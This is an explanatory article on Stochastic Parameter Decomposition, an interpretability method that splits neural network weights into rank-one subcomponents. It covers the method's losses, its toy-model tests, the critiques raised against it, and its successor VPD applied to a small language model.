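# Stochastic Parameter Decomposition: its limitations and open problems

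## How the method works and what its authors left open

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of matrices, with simple nonlinear functions in between. Training sets the numbers in those matrices, called weights or parameters, but doesn't show what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parameters do and recover the procedure a trained network follows. A large network is too big to study whole, so researchers first have to divide it into parts. It is unclear how to do this, because the obvious units (single neurons, attention heads, layers) often take part in several unrelated computations at once.

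Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits a model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. It favours a split in which the model needs only a few of the pieces to process any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, submitted on 25 June 2025, and tested it on toy models whose workings they knew in advance. All three were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, though Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on the paper at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

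### Why weights rather than activations

Most earlier tools decompose activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The best-known of these tools, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable feature. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares decomposing activations to studying a program through its runtime variables without reading its source code.

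The practical complaint about dictionary methods is that their results depend on the size of the dictionary. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer that only applies one linear map. A dictionary method can keep improving its score by adding ever narrower entries without revealing that the layer does a single thing. Decomposing the weights rules out this kind of padding because the pieces must sum to the original weights.

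In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan suggested that parameter decomposition amounts to a sparse autoencoder for a network's weights. Sharkey agreed that the two are similar, since both look for a short description made of few objects, but argued that studying parameters gets closer to the network's computations, while activations are only the results of those computations. Sharkey was also undecided on whether a network has one true decomposition or only a shortest and most convenient one. The builder of a toy model knows the intended decomposition, but for other networks the question remains open, and it affects what "correct" can mean for any method of this kind.

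SPD decomposes a network's weights into rank-one matrices, which the paper calls subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, a write vector $U$ and a read vector $V$. It takes the dot product of $V$ with the incoming activations $a$ and multiplies $U$ by the result, so its output always lies along $U$. With $V = (1, 0)$, $U = (2, 5)$ and $a = (3, 1)$, the dot product is 3 and the output is $(6, 15)$. A transformation whose outputs don't all lie along one direction needs several subcomponents. In an example from the explainer *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, a network stores the time of day as the angle of a clock hand. Moving three hours forward means rotating the hand by 45 degrees, which needs two rank-one matrices.

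Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The standard toy example maps five input features into two dimensions, where they point to the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so a readout of one feature also includes some of the others. A nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero then removes most of this interference. The mapping matrix has rank two, so two rank-one subcomponents would be enough to rebuild it, but most inputs would then need both. Five such subcomponents, one for each feature, rebuild it equally well, and an input containing one feature needs only one of them. SPD therefore allows more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix.

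A commenter in the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* doubted that a network's weights can in general be split into parts that sum to them. If superposition means that the same weights serve several computations at once, the commenter argued, the parts should sum to more than the weights. A defender of the method replied that in the existing theory of circuits in superposition, the circuits' weights do sum to the network's weights, and interference arises because one circuit's weights respond slightly to another circuit's activations. The defender had been unable to construct a general framework in which the circuits' weights don't sum this way. Known constructions therefore give the assumption decent support, but they don't prove that it holds for trained networks.

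### The three faults of APD

SPD replaced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which the same group, then at Apollo Research, had published in January 2025. Braun and colleagues set three requirements for a decomposition. The parts should sum to the original weights, as few parts as possible should be needed on any input, and each part should be simple, meaning that it spans few ranks and few layers. Without the simplicity requirement, a single part containing the whole network would meet the other two.

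APD runs the network once and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the $k$ parts that have the highest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Bushnaq and colleagues found three faults in this procedure.

APD's first problem is memory, because every part is a complete set of weights, as large as the network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) later decomposed a small language model with matrices of 768 by 3,072, each holding about 2.36 million numbers. A rank-one piece of such a matrix needs only two vectors, or 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, about 600 times fewer. Splitting the matrix into 3,072 full-size parts would take about 7.2 billion numbers, while 3,072 rank-one pieces take 11.8 million, five times the original matrix.

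APD also requires choosing $k$, the expected number of active parts, before training. Nobody knows that number for a real network, and APD found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings. The last fault is APD's reliance on gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a weight, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole part. These errors have lasting effects because APD then trains the wrong parts to do the job.

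Braun and colleagues had already listed all three among their next steps. They also listed a fourth, their method's bias towards mechanisms within a single layer, which SPD still has.

### SPD step by step

The target network stays frozen throughout. For each of its weight matrices $W^l$, SPD sets up $C$ subcomponents and trains them so that

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top .$$

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition does not decompose the biases, which are the constants a network adds after each matrix multiplication. It treats them as one extra part that is always on.

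To determine which subcomponents matter for each input $x$, SPD next assigns every subcomponent a causal importance $g^l_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. A small separate network predicts this importance from a single number, $h^l_c(x) = V^l_c \cdot a^l(x)$, where $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector entering the matrix. In most of the experiments, this network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons and 49 trainable parameters in total. A clipping function keeps the result between 0 and 1, with a slight slope outside that range so that training doesn't stall where the function would otherwise be flat.

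Importance here means resistance to removal. If a subcomponent has $g = 0$, one should be able to delete it, halve it or leave it alone, in any combination with the other unimportant ones, and see the same output. To test this, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask,

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r ,$$

with $r$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With $g = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$ the mask is 0.6. With $g = 1$ it is always 1, and with $g = 0$ it can land anywhere from 0 to 1. The masked pieces add up to a new matrix $W'^l$, and the network runs again with the new matrices in place of the old.

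*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* explains why the masks are random rather than simply set to $g$. A layer that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged should decompose into two pieces, both always active. If every mask were set to $g$, a misleading decomposition would score better. It has many pieces arranged in a circle, and the importance predictors switch on only the piece that points along the current input, so one piece is active instead of two. Extra pieces that never switch on can make the pieces sum to the original weights. The predictors are then doing part of the layer's computation. Random masks partly switch on the supposedly inactive pieces, which makes the output wrong, so this decomposition no longer scores better.

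Four losses drive the training. The faithfulness loss is the average squared gap between the original weights and the sum of the pieces, over all $N$ parameters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j} - \sum_{c} U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2 .$$

It prevents SPD from finding a different network that happens to behave the same way. The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the masked network's output with the original output, using a measure of difference $D$ and averaging over $S$ random draws:

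$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x \mid W'(x, r^{(s)})),\; f(x \mid W)\big) .$$

This loss penalizes the predictors for marking a needed piece as unimportant. In principle, the output should stay the same for each of the infinitely many possible values of $r$, but the authors found that one draw per training step was enough.

Masking every matrix at once makes for a noisy signal, so a layerwise version masks one of the $L$ matrices at a time and leaves the rest intact, still measuring the difference at the network's final output:

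$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D(\hat{y}_{l,s}, y) .$$

Here $y$ is the original network's output on $x$, and $\hat{y}_{l,s}$ is the output when only matrix $l$ is masked, using random draw $s$.

With these three losses alone, the predictors could answer $g = 1$ for everything and score perfectly. The importance minimality loss closes that exit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |g^l_c(x)|^p , \qquad p > 0 .$$

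The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}} .$$

The minimality penalty rises if a needed piece is cut in two, because both halves would still be necessary and keep an importance near 1. It also acts on the importances and not on the size of the pieces, whereas APD's simplicity penalty shrank its pieces until they no longer summed properly to the weights.

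So $\beta_3$ replaces $k$ as the setting that controls how many pieces are active. If it is too low, unneeded pieces stay active, and if it is too high, the importances of needed pieces fall below 1 and reconstruction gets worse. Bushnaq and colleagues say it needs much less precise tuning than $k$, but Goodfire's companion piece acknowledges that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings.

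### What the authors left open

In their introduction, Bushnaq and colleagues name two remaining challenges, scale and grouping. The largest network they decomposed had only about 102,000 weights to split, and they expected larger networks to need more stable training. Compute is also a concern, because each training step runs the target network once, the fully masked network once, and one more network for every matrix. A model with 24 matrices therefore needs 26 forward passes per step. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied parameter decomposition to models as large as Qwen-3-8b, but Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, still describe scaling to large models as requiring vast compute.

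The grouping problem arises because the method splits a network into rank-one subcomponents. A mechanism that has higher rank or runs through several layers is split across several subcomponents, which then have to be grouped. This was easy in the toy models, because the authors knew which subcomponents belonged to the same mechanism and could see them switch on together. They had no algorithm for the general case. They wanted one that finds the grouping with the shortest overall description of what the network does, and the 2026 paper includes a first attempt.

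The method was also unstable in experiments on the toy models closest in structure to real networks, those that spread a computation over two or three layers. Its results varied with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values. The authors suspected unlucky initialisation and left the matter for later.

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more tentative concern about the importance predictors. Each predictor receives a single number, $h$, from one point in the network, so two inputs that produce the same $h$ must receive the same $g$, whatever later layers do with the result. If a later layer uses the subcomponent's contribution on one input but erases it on the other, the safe prediction is a high $g$ for both, and the subcomponent then counts as active on an input where nothing depends on it. The paper says only that information from later layers may be necessary, and suggests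 predictors that take in more of the network. The method allows predictors of any complexity, provided the random masks stop them from doing the network's computation themselves. Later versions did adopt richer predictors.

SPD's bias towards single layers follows from the minimality loss. A mechanism that fits into one rank-one piece adds about 1 to the penalty, while the same computation spread over three matrices needs at least three pieces and adds about 3. When a network can be decomposed either way, SPD will tend towards the single-piece description because of the network's architecture, not what it computes. The authors thought a less biased loss might be desirable but did not propose one.

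The authors also make suggestions in the discussion that they do not present as fixes for known faults. A subcomponent could have rank one but span every matrix in every layer, which might reduce the grouping needed afterwards. Researchers could also train networks that are already decomposed, or use SPD to study how networks memorise and how much their parameters can store.

The following year, the same group identified two weaknesses missing from the 2025 list. Bushnaq and colleagues had assumed that rank-one pieces are simple enough to need no further penalty, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that several unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and that the minimality loss then does not favor separating them. The second weakness is that SPD samples its masks at random without searching for harmful ablations, so a decomposition can pass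 its test even if ablating some particular combination of "unimportant" pieces would wreck the output.

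## Tests on toy models whose mechanisms are known

Researchers can check a decomposition of a toy model against a known answer. Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the three toy models that Braun and colleagues had used to test APD, and on two harder ones that APD could not handle. SPD came close to the expected answer on all five. The evidence is weaker for one part of the later models, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not firmly know the answer for that part beforehand.

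### Features stored in superposition

The simplest test uses the pentagon model, which squeezes five features into two dimensions. The network computes

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $W$ does the squeezing, its transpose reads the features back out, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the network has to reproduce its input. The correct decomposition has one piece per feature, which holds that feature's column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. A larger version squeezes 40 features into ten dimensions.

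To score the result, Bushnaq and colleagues took each column $j$ of $W$ and looked for the piece whose own column $j$ points most nearly the same way. The average cosine of the angle between the two is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_c \, \cos\!\big(U_c V_{c,j},\; W_{:,j}\big),$$

with $m$ the number of features. They also divided the length of the best-matching column by the length of the true one. A value of 1 is perfect on both scores.

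| Toy model | Pieces expected | Cosine match for $W$ | Size ratio for $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, identity matrix inserted | 5 + 2 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, identity matrix inserted | 40 + 10 | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's pieces had a size ratio of about 0.9 on the two plain models, so SPD removed most of the shrinkage. SPD's result on these models was also consistent across random seeds. Neither score would reveal surplus pieces, or a piece with stray weights in other columns, but the plots of the small model rule out both. Of SPD's 20 pieces, five represented one column each, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

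The models with an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, test whether SPD uses more pieces than it needs when extra ones are available. The matrix sits between the step that compresses the input and the step that reads it out. In the small model, it should split into two pieces, like the copying layer described earlier. SPD found exactly those two and the five for $W$, seven in all. It also found the predicted 50 in the larger model, while APD failed this test.

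The two-by-two identity matrix cannot also be split into five rank-one pieces that each pass one feature's direction through unchanged. Each such piece has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, so the five would add up to a matrix with trace 5, but the identity has trace 2. The faithfulness loss therefore rules out this decomposition. $W$ does not have this problem because its five inputs arrive on separate axes.

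### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues built the next model to study what they called compressed computation. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ maps 100 input features into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. A single layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies ReLU and writes back through $W_{\text{out}}$. The transpose of $W_E$ then maps the stream to the outputs. Each feature is nonzero 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1, and the target for feature $i$ is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the 50 neurons have to supply 100 ReLU functions. A naive network would compute only 50 of the functions, with one neuron for each. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons and reaches a lower loss.

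SPD split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 pieces, one per feature. When the authors fed in a single feature with value 0.75, only its own piece switched on. They also measured how much each neuron contributes to each function, by multiplying the weight with which it reads feature $i$ by the weight with which it writes to output $i$:

$$\text{contribution}(i) = (W_E^\top W_{\text{out}})_{i,:} \odot (W_{\text{in}} W_E)_{:,i} .$$

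The pieces closely reproduced the network's own contributions for all 100 features. SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ differently, into 50 pieces, many of which activate for any input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single component of rank 50. They attribute APD's earlier split of the same matrix into 100 components, roughly one per feature, to a badly chosen $k$.

The count of 100 for $W_{\text{in}}$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because the run had exactly 100 pieces available per matrix and could not have found more. Two deeper models avoid this problem. One spreads the 50 neurons over two layers, and the other spreads 51 neurons over three layers and computes 102 functions. SPD had 400 and 500 pieces per matrix in these models, and it still found 100 and 102 input components, each using neurons in every layer. The output matrices again formed one block, of rank 50 in the two-layer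 model and 51 in the three-layer one.

These successes were harder to get. The three-layer run used importance predictors with 128 hidden neurons instead of 16, and took about 70,000 steps to converge. Both deeper models were sensitive to the random seed, but the paper gives no success rate across seeds. In the two-layer model, the pieces' neuron contributions came out slightly too large. The cause was not established, though the paper suggests it may be poorly chosen settings.

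### The dispute over the output matrix

The compressed computation networks were produced by training, without a known correct decomposition built in. Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure whether $W_{\text{out}}$ held one mechanism per function, as Braun and colleagues had concluded from APD, or a single mechanism that copies the whole layer's output into the residual stream. They settled on the single mechanism mainly because SPD found it so clearly, though they added that it seemed to fit a then-unpublished theory of computation in superposition. The output matrix is therefore weak evidence that SPD finds right answers, since they had used SPD to decide what the right answer was.

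A critic made this point on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, in the thread on the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues. The critic argued that the faithfulness loss limits SPD to recovering an exact basis or returning a whole linear map. The 100 features in the stream are linearly independent, so 100 rank-one pieces can read them off exactly, and the critic was not impressed that SPD finds those pieces. The critic considered $W_{\text{out}}$ the interesting step, because it turns the activations of 50 neurons into 100 answers, and said that SPD reveals nothing about it.

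Someone writing as one of the paper's authors replied that one global linear map is the right answer. They argued that in a network with a residual stream, reading out each circuit's result separately adds a lot of noise for little gain, so a good network will often apply $W_{\text{out}}$ to everything at once, and SPD should show this. The author admitted to having assumed the opposite until Linda Linsefors pointed out the mistake. The author expected SPD to usually split a matrix that is directly followed by a nonlinearity.

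The trace calculation also applies here, and it shows that 100 pieces that each produced one function's full output could not add up to a matrix of rank 50. So the critic is right that faithfulness forbids the split, and the author is right that this matrix has no clean split.

The critic remained worried about transformers, the networks behind language models, where every such output matrix has a direct linear path to the final prediction. If SPD never splits these matrices, it would miss much of the computation. The critic also expected interference to be arranged helpfully in real networks, which is impossible in this toy model because its embedding is fixed. The author doubted that interference could be made helpful in general. Neither offered measurements from a real network on this point. The author was confident that SPD can find more pieces than a matrix's larger dimension, citing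 a preliminary result on one matrix in a tiny language model, but conceded that no toy model in the paper directly shows this.

The critic's other objection was that the toy model may not compute in superposition at all. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, make the case in detail; a version had appeared on LessWrong in 2025. The random directions in the stream interfere slightly with one another, as the pentagon's do, so to hit the target the neurons must supply more than the ReLU functions:

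$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E .$$

Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained network's advantage over the naive one depends on the matrix $M$, which mixes the features together. Ignoring a function adds an average loss of $\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \tfrac16$, so the naive network, which ignores half of the functions, has a loss of about 0.083 per function. With $M$ set to zero, the trained network no longer beat this loss on sparse inputs. With a random $M$, its loss improved as they increased the typical size of the entries, up to about 0.03. When they took a network trained with $M$ and fine-tuned it without $M$, it immediately returned to the naive loss.

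They could not fully reverse-engineer the network. Weights they built from $M$ alone beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network, so the "probably" in the title is warranted. Still, the experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that the network beats the naive loss by computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

SPD's split of $W_{\text{in}}$ can still be correct despite this, because each feature enters along its own direction regardless of what the neurons then do with it. But it casts doubt on describing each piece as the part that computes one ReLU function. The neuron contributions can't resolve this doubt, because they compare the pieces' weights with the network's weights and would match just as well if both were mixing features. Braun and colleagues had suspected that compressed computation might be subtly different from computation in superposition. On LessWrong,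 the author agreed that the model was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped". The two- and three-layer versions have the same problem because they share the model's task and random embedding.

### Setting the minimality penalty

The decomposition of $W_{\text{out}}$ also seemed to depend on $\beta_3$, the weight on the importance minimality loss. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer model with several values of $\beta_3$. A middle value gave the clean block of rank 50, but at high values $W_{\text{out}}$ split into about one piece per feature, much like the APD decomposition they had rejected.

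Most of that splitting came from an error in the method. The 2025 version let importances fall slightly below zero. Its clipping function kept a slope of 0.01 there, so a raw prediction of −10 became an importance of −0.1, and the mask could land anywhere from −0.1 to 1. The reasoning was that a piece with no effect on the output could safely be multiplied by a small negative number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the 2026 paper on SPD's successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), reports that negative masks made training unstable. Bushnaq and colleagues called the error a "math bug" in their LessWrong announcement of VPD. They now clip the mask at zero and use the slope only when computing gradients, so that a switched-off piece can still recover. With that change, the splitting at high coefficients largely disappears.

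This correction strengthens the case for the rank-50 answer, which no longer looks like the result of a lucky setting. The coefficient still matters, though. The values chosen in 2025 were $3\times10^{-3}$ for the pentagon model, $10^{-4}$ for the 40-feature model, $10^{-5}$ for the one- and two-layer networks, and $5\times10^{-6}$ for the three-layer network. This range, a factor of 600, overstates the difference because the exponent $p$ in the penalty was 1 for the pentagon model and 2 for the others. Before the coefficient is applied, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty with $p=1$ and 0.01 with $p=2$. Among the models with $p=2$, the range is a factor of 20.

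Bushnaq and colleagues note that any positive coefficient would work in an idealised setting where the loss has no sampling noise, numerical precision is unlimited, and inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output. Under superposition, however, inactive mechanisms always affect the output slightly, so in practice the coefficient also determines how much of this effect counts as noise.

For networks without a known answer, the authors suggest several ways to choose it:

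- The decomposed network should perform almost as well as the original.
- The reconstruction losses should be no larger than the interference one would expect from superposition.
- At least some importances should equal 1 on most inputs. If they don't, the coefficient is probably too high.
- The decomposition should recover any mechanism the researchers already know. In a language model's embedding matrix, for instance, each vocabulary item should get its own mechanism.

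Where no mechanism is known, a proposed test plants one by inserting an identity matrix into a language model, then checks that SPD returns it as a single high-rank component. This test and the embedding are useful together because a method that lumps everything together could pass the identity test but would fail on the embedding, while a method that splits too much would do the reverse. Neither covers the harder case of a matrix that serves many partly overlapping computations.

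### Circuits that add up to rank one

No choice of coefficient fixes the rank-one weakness mentioned earlier, which the 2026 paper illustrates with a construction known as ping pong superposition. It packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight share exactly the same origin neurons or the same target neurons. If eight circuits write along the same vector $u$, their sum is

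$$u v_1^\top + \dots + u v_8^\top = u\,(v_1 + \dots + v_8)^\top ,$$

which is again a rank-one matrix. A single piece can therefore stand in for all eight circuits. It is needed whenever any one of them is needed, so it adds exactly as much to the minimality loss as eight separate pieces would. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same fault in some of their own VPD decompositions, where one piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

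Their remedy is a second penalty, which charges more per use for pieces that are used often. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g_c|^p$ for piece $c$ over a batch of $n$ positions, the places in the text at which the model makes a prediction. The frequency minimality loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency-minimality}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) .$$

In a batch of 1,024 positions with importances of either 0 or 1, a piece that serves two circuits and is needed at 512 positions has a penalty of $\tfrac{512}{1024}\log_2 513 \approx 4.50$. Splitting it into two pieces, each needed at 256 positions, lowers the total to $2 \times \tfrac{256}{1024}\log_2 257 \approx 4.00$. The plain minimality penalty, which lacks the logarithm, is 0.5 in both cases. The gap is wider in the ping pong construction. If exactly one circuit is active at each position and all 64 are used equally often, the total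 penalty is about 7.01 for eight merged pieces and 4.09 for 64 separate ones.

Information theory gives a reason for the logarithm. Storing a piece with limited precision introduces a small error, which does damage at every position where the network uses the piece. Pieces used more often therefore need more precision, and the number of bits required grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. The authors say they chose this form largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one. It addresses one way a rank-one matrix can hide several computations, but they expect there may be others, and they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

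## Moving from toy models to transformers

Each toy model above takes a single vector as input. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes every position at once. Its attention layers move information between positions. At each position, a query matrix and a key matrix each compute a vector, and the match between one position's query and an earlier position's key determines how much information the later position takes from the earlier one. A value matrix computes that information, and an output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. Whether a subcomponent matters at one position can therefore depend on the activations at another.

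### Importance that depends on context

SPD's original importance predictors miss this dependence because each receives one number from one position. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) illustrates the problem with the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A predictor that receives only the vector for "bank" must give both occurrences the same importance, although the second probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager". The problem is worst for the value and output matrices, since later positions may attend to one "bank" and not the other. It can be milder for the query and key matrices, because some models add position information to their input, which makes the two vectors slightly different.

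Christensen and Smith put a small single-head attention layer in front of the predictors. The layer gathers information from the other positions and joins it to the original vector. Each subcomponent's predictor then works from the combined vector. This slowed training from 12 steps a second to 10 on sequences of 64 tokens, and from 9 to 6 on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Without an optimised attention routine, training on the longer sequences ran at only 2 steps a second.

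The new predictors were tested on a toy attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Its input is a sequence of 64 tokens in which a special token $s$ appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model has to predict the token $m$ that followed the first $s$. It can only do this in two steps, using a circuit known as an induction head. In the first layer, the position of $m$ attends to the first $s$ and records that $s$ came just before it. In the second layer, the final $s$ attends to $m$ and copies its identity.

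SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each of the six query, key and value matrices. It used one in every matrix except the second layer's value matrix, where it used eleven. About five of those eleven were active at the position of $m$. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more subcomponents because it has to convey which of 128 tokens $m$ is, which a single direction can't do. Most of the activity was at the positions where the two-step circuit needs it.

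The first layer's attention pattern matched the original less well than the second layer's did, with a divergence of 0.385 against 0.002, where zero means identical. The training loss covered only the final prediction, so one possible explanation is that the first layer attends differently at positions that don't affect the answer.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the model goes unused, and training can create a new shortcut in the unused parts. The shortcut often appeared in the last layer, which kept more subcomponents active than necessary so that the other layers could keep very few. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith added losses that use the decomposed weights in a random subset of layers and the original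 weights elsewhere, so a shortcut can't rely on the decomposed weights of any particular layer.

The run found 96 active subcomponents. Three of them were each specific to one athlete, two to Kobe Bryant and one to Tiger Woods. All three were in the first layer's feedforward block, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Suppressing their directions in the original model sharply lowered the probability of the right sport and left unrelated facts largely intact.

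This is encouraging for locating a fact, but it is weak evidence that SPD can decompose a language model. The GPT-2 run didn't use the new attention step; its predictors received the activation vector from a single position. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that their models are small, that their evaluation is qualitative and tied to particular tasks, and that the correct answer is hard to establish even for tiny transformers. They also caution against comparing the count of 96 with results from pruning methods, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still does something: it spreads its attention evenly over the sequence.

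### A whole language model

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a complete language model that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has four layers and about 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the table that turns tokens into vectors. They did not decompose that table, but split the other 24 matrices, six in each layer, into 38,912 subcomponents.

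| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per position, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as in use if its average causal importance is above one millionth, and as needed at a position if its causal importance there is above zero. The 205 needed subcomponents average between eight and nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768.

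The subcomponents in use don't have to add up to the original weights. Layer 1's query matrix, for example, has only 15 in use, and 15 rank-one matrices sum to a matrix of rank 15 at most. If the trained matrix has a higher rank, the rest of it must lie in subcomponents that are almost never needed, or in the $\Delta$-component, which is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Including the $\Delta$-component makes parameter faithfulness exact by construction. VPD fixes its causal importance at zero, so the ablation tests can remove it too, and a separate penalty keeps it small.

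### An importance function larger than the model

VPD predicts all the causal importances with a single transformer that takes input from the whole target model, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggested in 2025. At every position, this transformer receives the activations entering all 24 matrices and compresses them from 27,648 numbers to 2,048. Eight transformer layers process the result, and a final matrix produces 38,912 causal importances. Attention runs in both directions, so the importance of a subcomponent at "bank" can depend on the later word "manager". It can also depend on later layers of the target model.

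The function is very large. The following estimate comes from the published dimensions, not from a total given by Bushnaq and colleagues. It assumes the usual four square matrices in each attention layer and ignores biases and other small terms:

$$27{,}648 \times 2{,}048 \;+\; 8\,\big(4 \times 2{,}048^2 + 2 \times 2{,}048 \times 8{,}192\big) \;+\; 2{,}048 \times 38{,}912 .$$

The three terms come to about 56.6, 402.7 and 79.7 million, or 539 million parameters in total. That is about 19 times the 28 million parameters under decomposition, and more than four times the roughly 121 million numbers in the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger target models to need an even larger function. They also consider the current design fairly simple for the task and suspect that a better architecture would predict importances more accurately.

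An importance function this powerful might do some of the target model's computation itself. Bushnaq and colleagues argued in 2025 that SPD should work with any method of predicting importances, whereas dictionary learning is more restricted. In dictionary learning, if only a very complicated rule can detect a feature in a network's activations, one may doubt that the network represents the feature at all. SPD's importance function only sets how far each subcomponent may be ablated.

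The argument depends on the ablation tests. If the output stays the same under every permitted mask, the function can't be contributing anything, because one permitted mask leaves every subcomponent at full strength and so gives back the original network. But training samples only some of the masks. A powerful function could therefore select subcomponents that together produce the right output under those masks without matching how the target model works.

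Bushnaq and colleagues found that adding a loss whose masks exactly equal the importances makes almost perfect reconstruction under those masks trivial to achieve, and they don't treat a good score on it as evidence that the decomposition captures more of the model. Christensen and Smith included such a loss, alongside the random masks, to help training converge. The close match they report for the induction-head model when only the important subcomponents are kept is therefore weaker evidence for the decomposition than it appears.

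### Cheaper masking, but still a lot of tuning

SPD's layerwise loss took a lot of compute because it needed a separate run for every matrix. VPD avoids this by drawing a random number between 1 and 24 at each position, picking that many matrices at random and masking only those. A single run can mask one matrix at one position and all 24 at another. This takes no more compute than masking everything at once and covers a wider variety of ablations than SPD's two losses. Christensen and Smith's partial losses work in a similar way but were meant to block shortcuts.

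Training still took a lot of compute. The decomposition ran for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, each 512 tokens long, for a total of about 13 billion tokens. This is a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the target model, but each step also had to train the much larger importance function and search for harmful masks.

VPD also lowers the exponent $p$ in the minimality penalties steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 over the whole run. Ideally, the penalty would count the subcomponents with importance above zero. A small $p$ comes close to that, but a large $p$ is easier to optimise, so VPD starts with a large $p$ and reduces it. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and about 0.40 at the end, so small leftover importances are penalised more and more heavily. The number of active subcomponents therefore keeps falling during training, and an early count is a poor predictor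 of the final one.

VPD has five loss terms, each with its own coefficient:

| Loss term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 |
| Size of the $\Delta$-components | 10,000,000 |

The last coefficient is so large because the term it multiplies, an average of squared differences between weights, is tiny. Once multiplied, this term accounts for about 24.0 of the final total loss of 24.62, so the total is a poor guide to how good a decomposition is. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend raising this coefficient in steps of ten until the subcomponents, without the $\Delta$-components, almost reproduce the model's output. They usually leave the two reconstruction coefficients at 0.5.

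The VPD settings that need the most adjustment for a new model are the importance minimality coefficient, the learning rate, and the learning rate of the optimiser that searches for harmful masks. The first was already the most sensitive loss coefficient in SPD, and the third is new in VPD.

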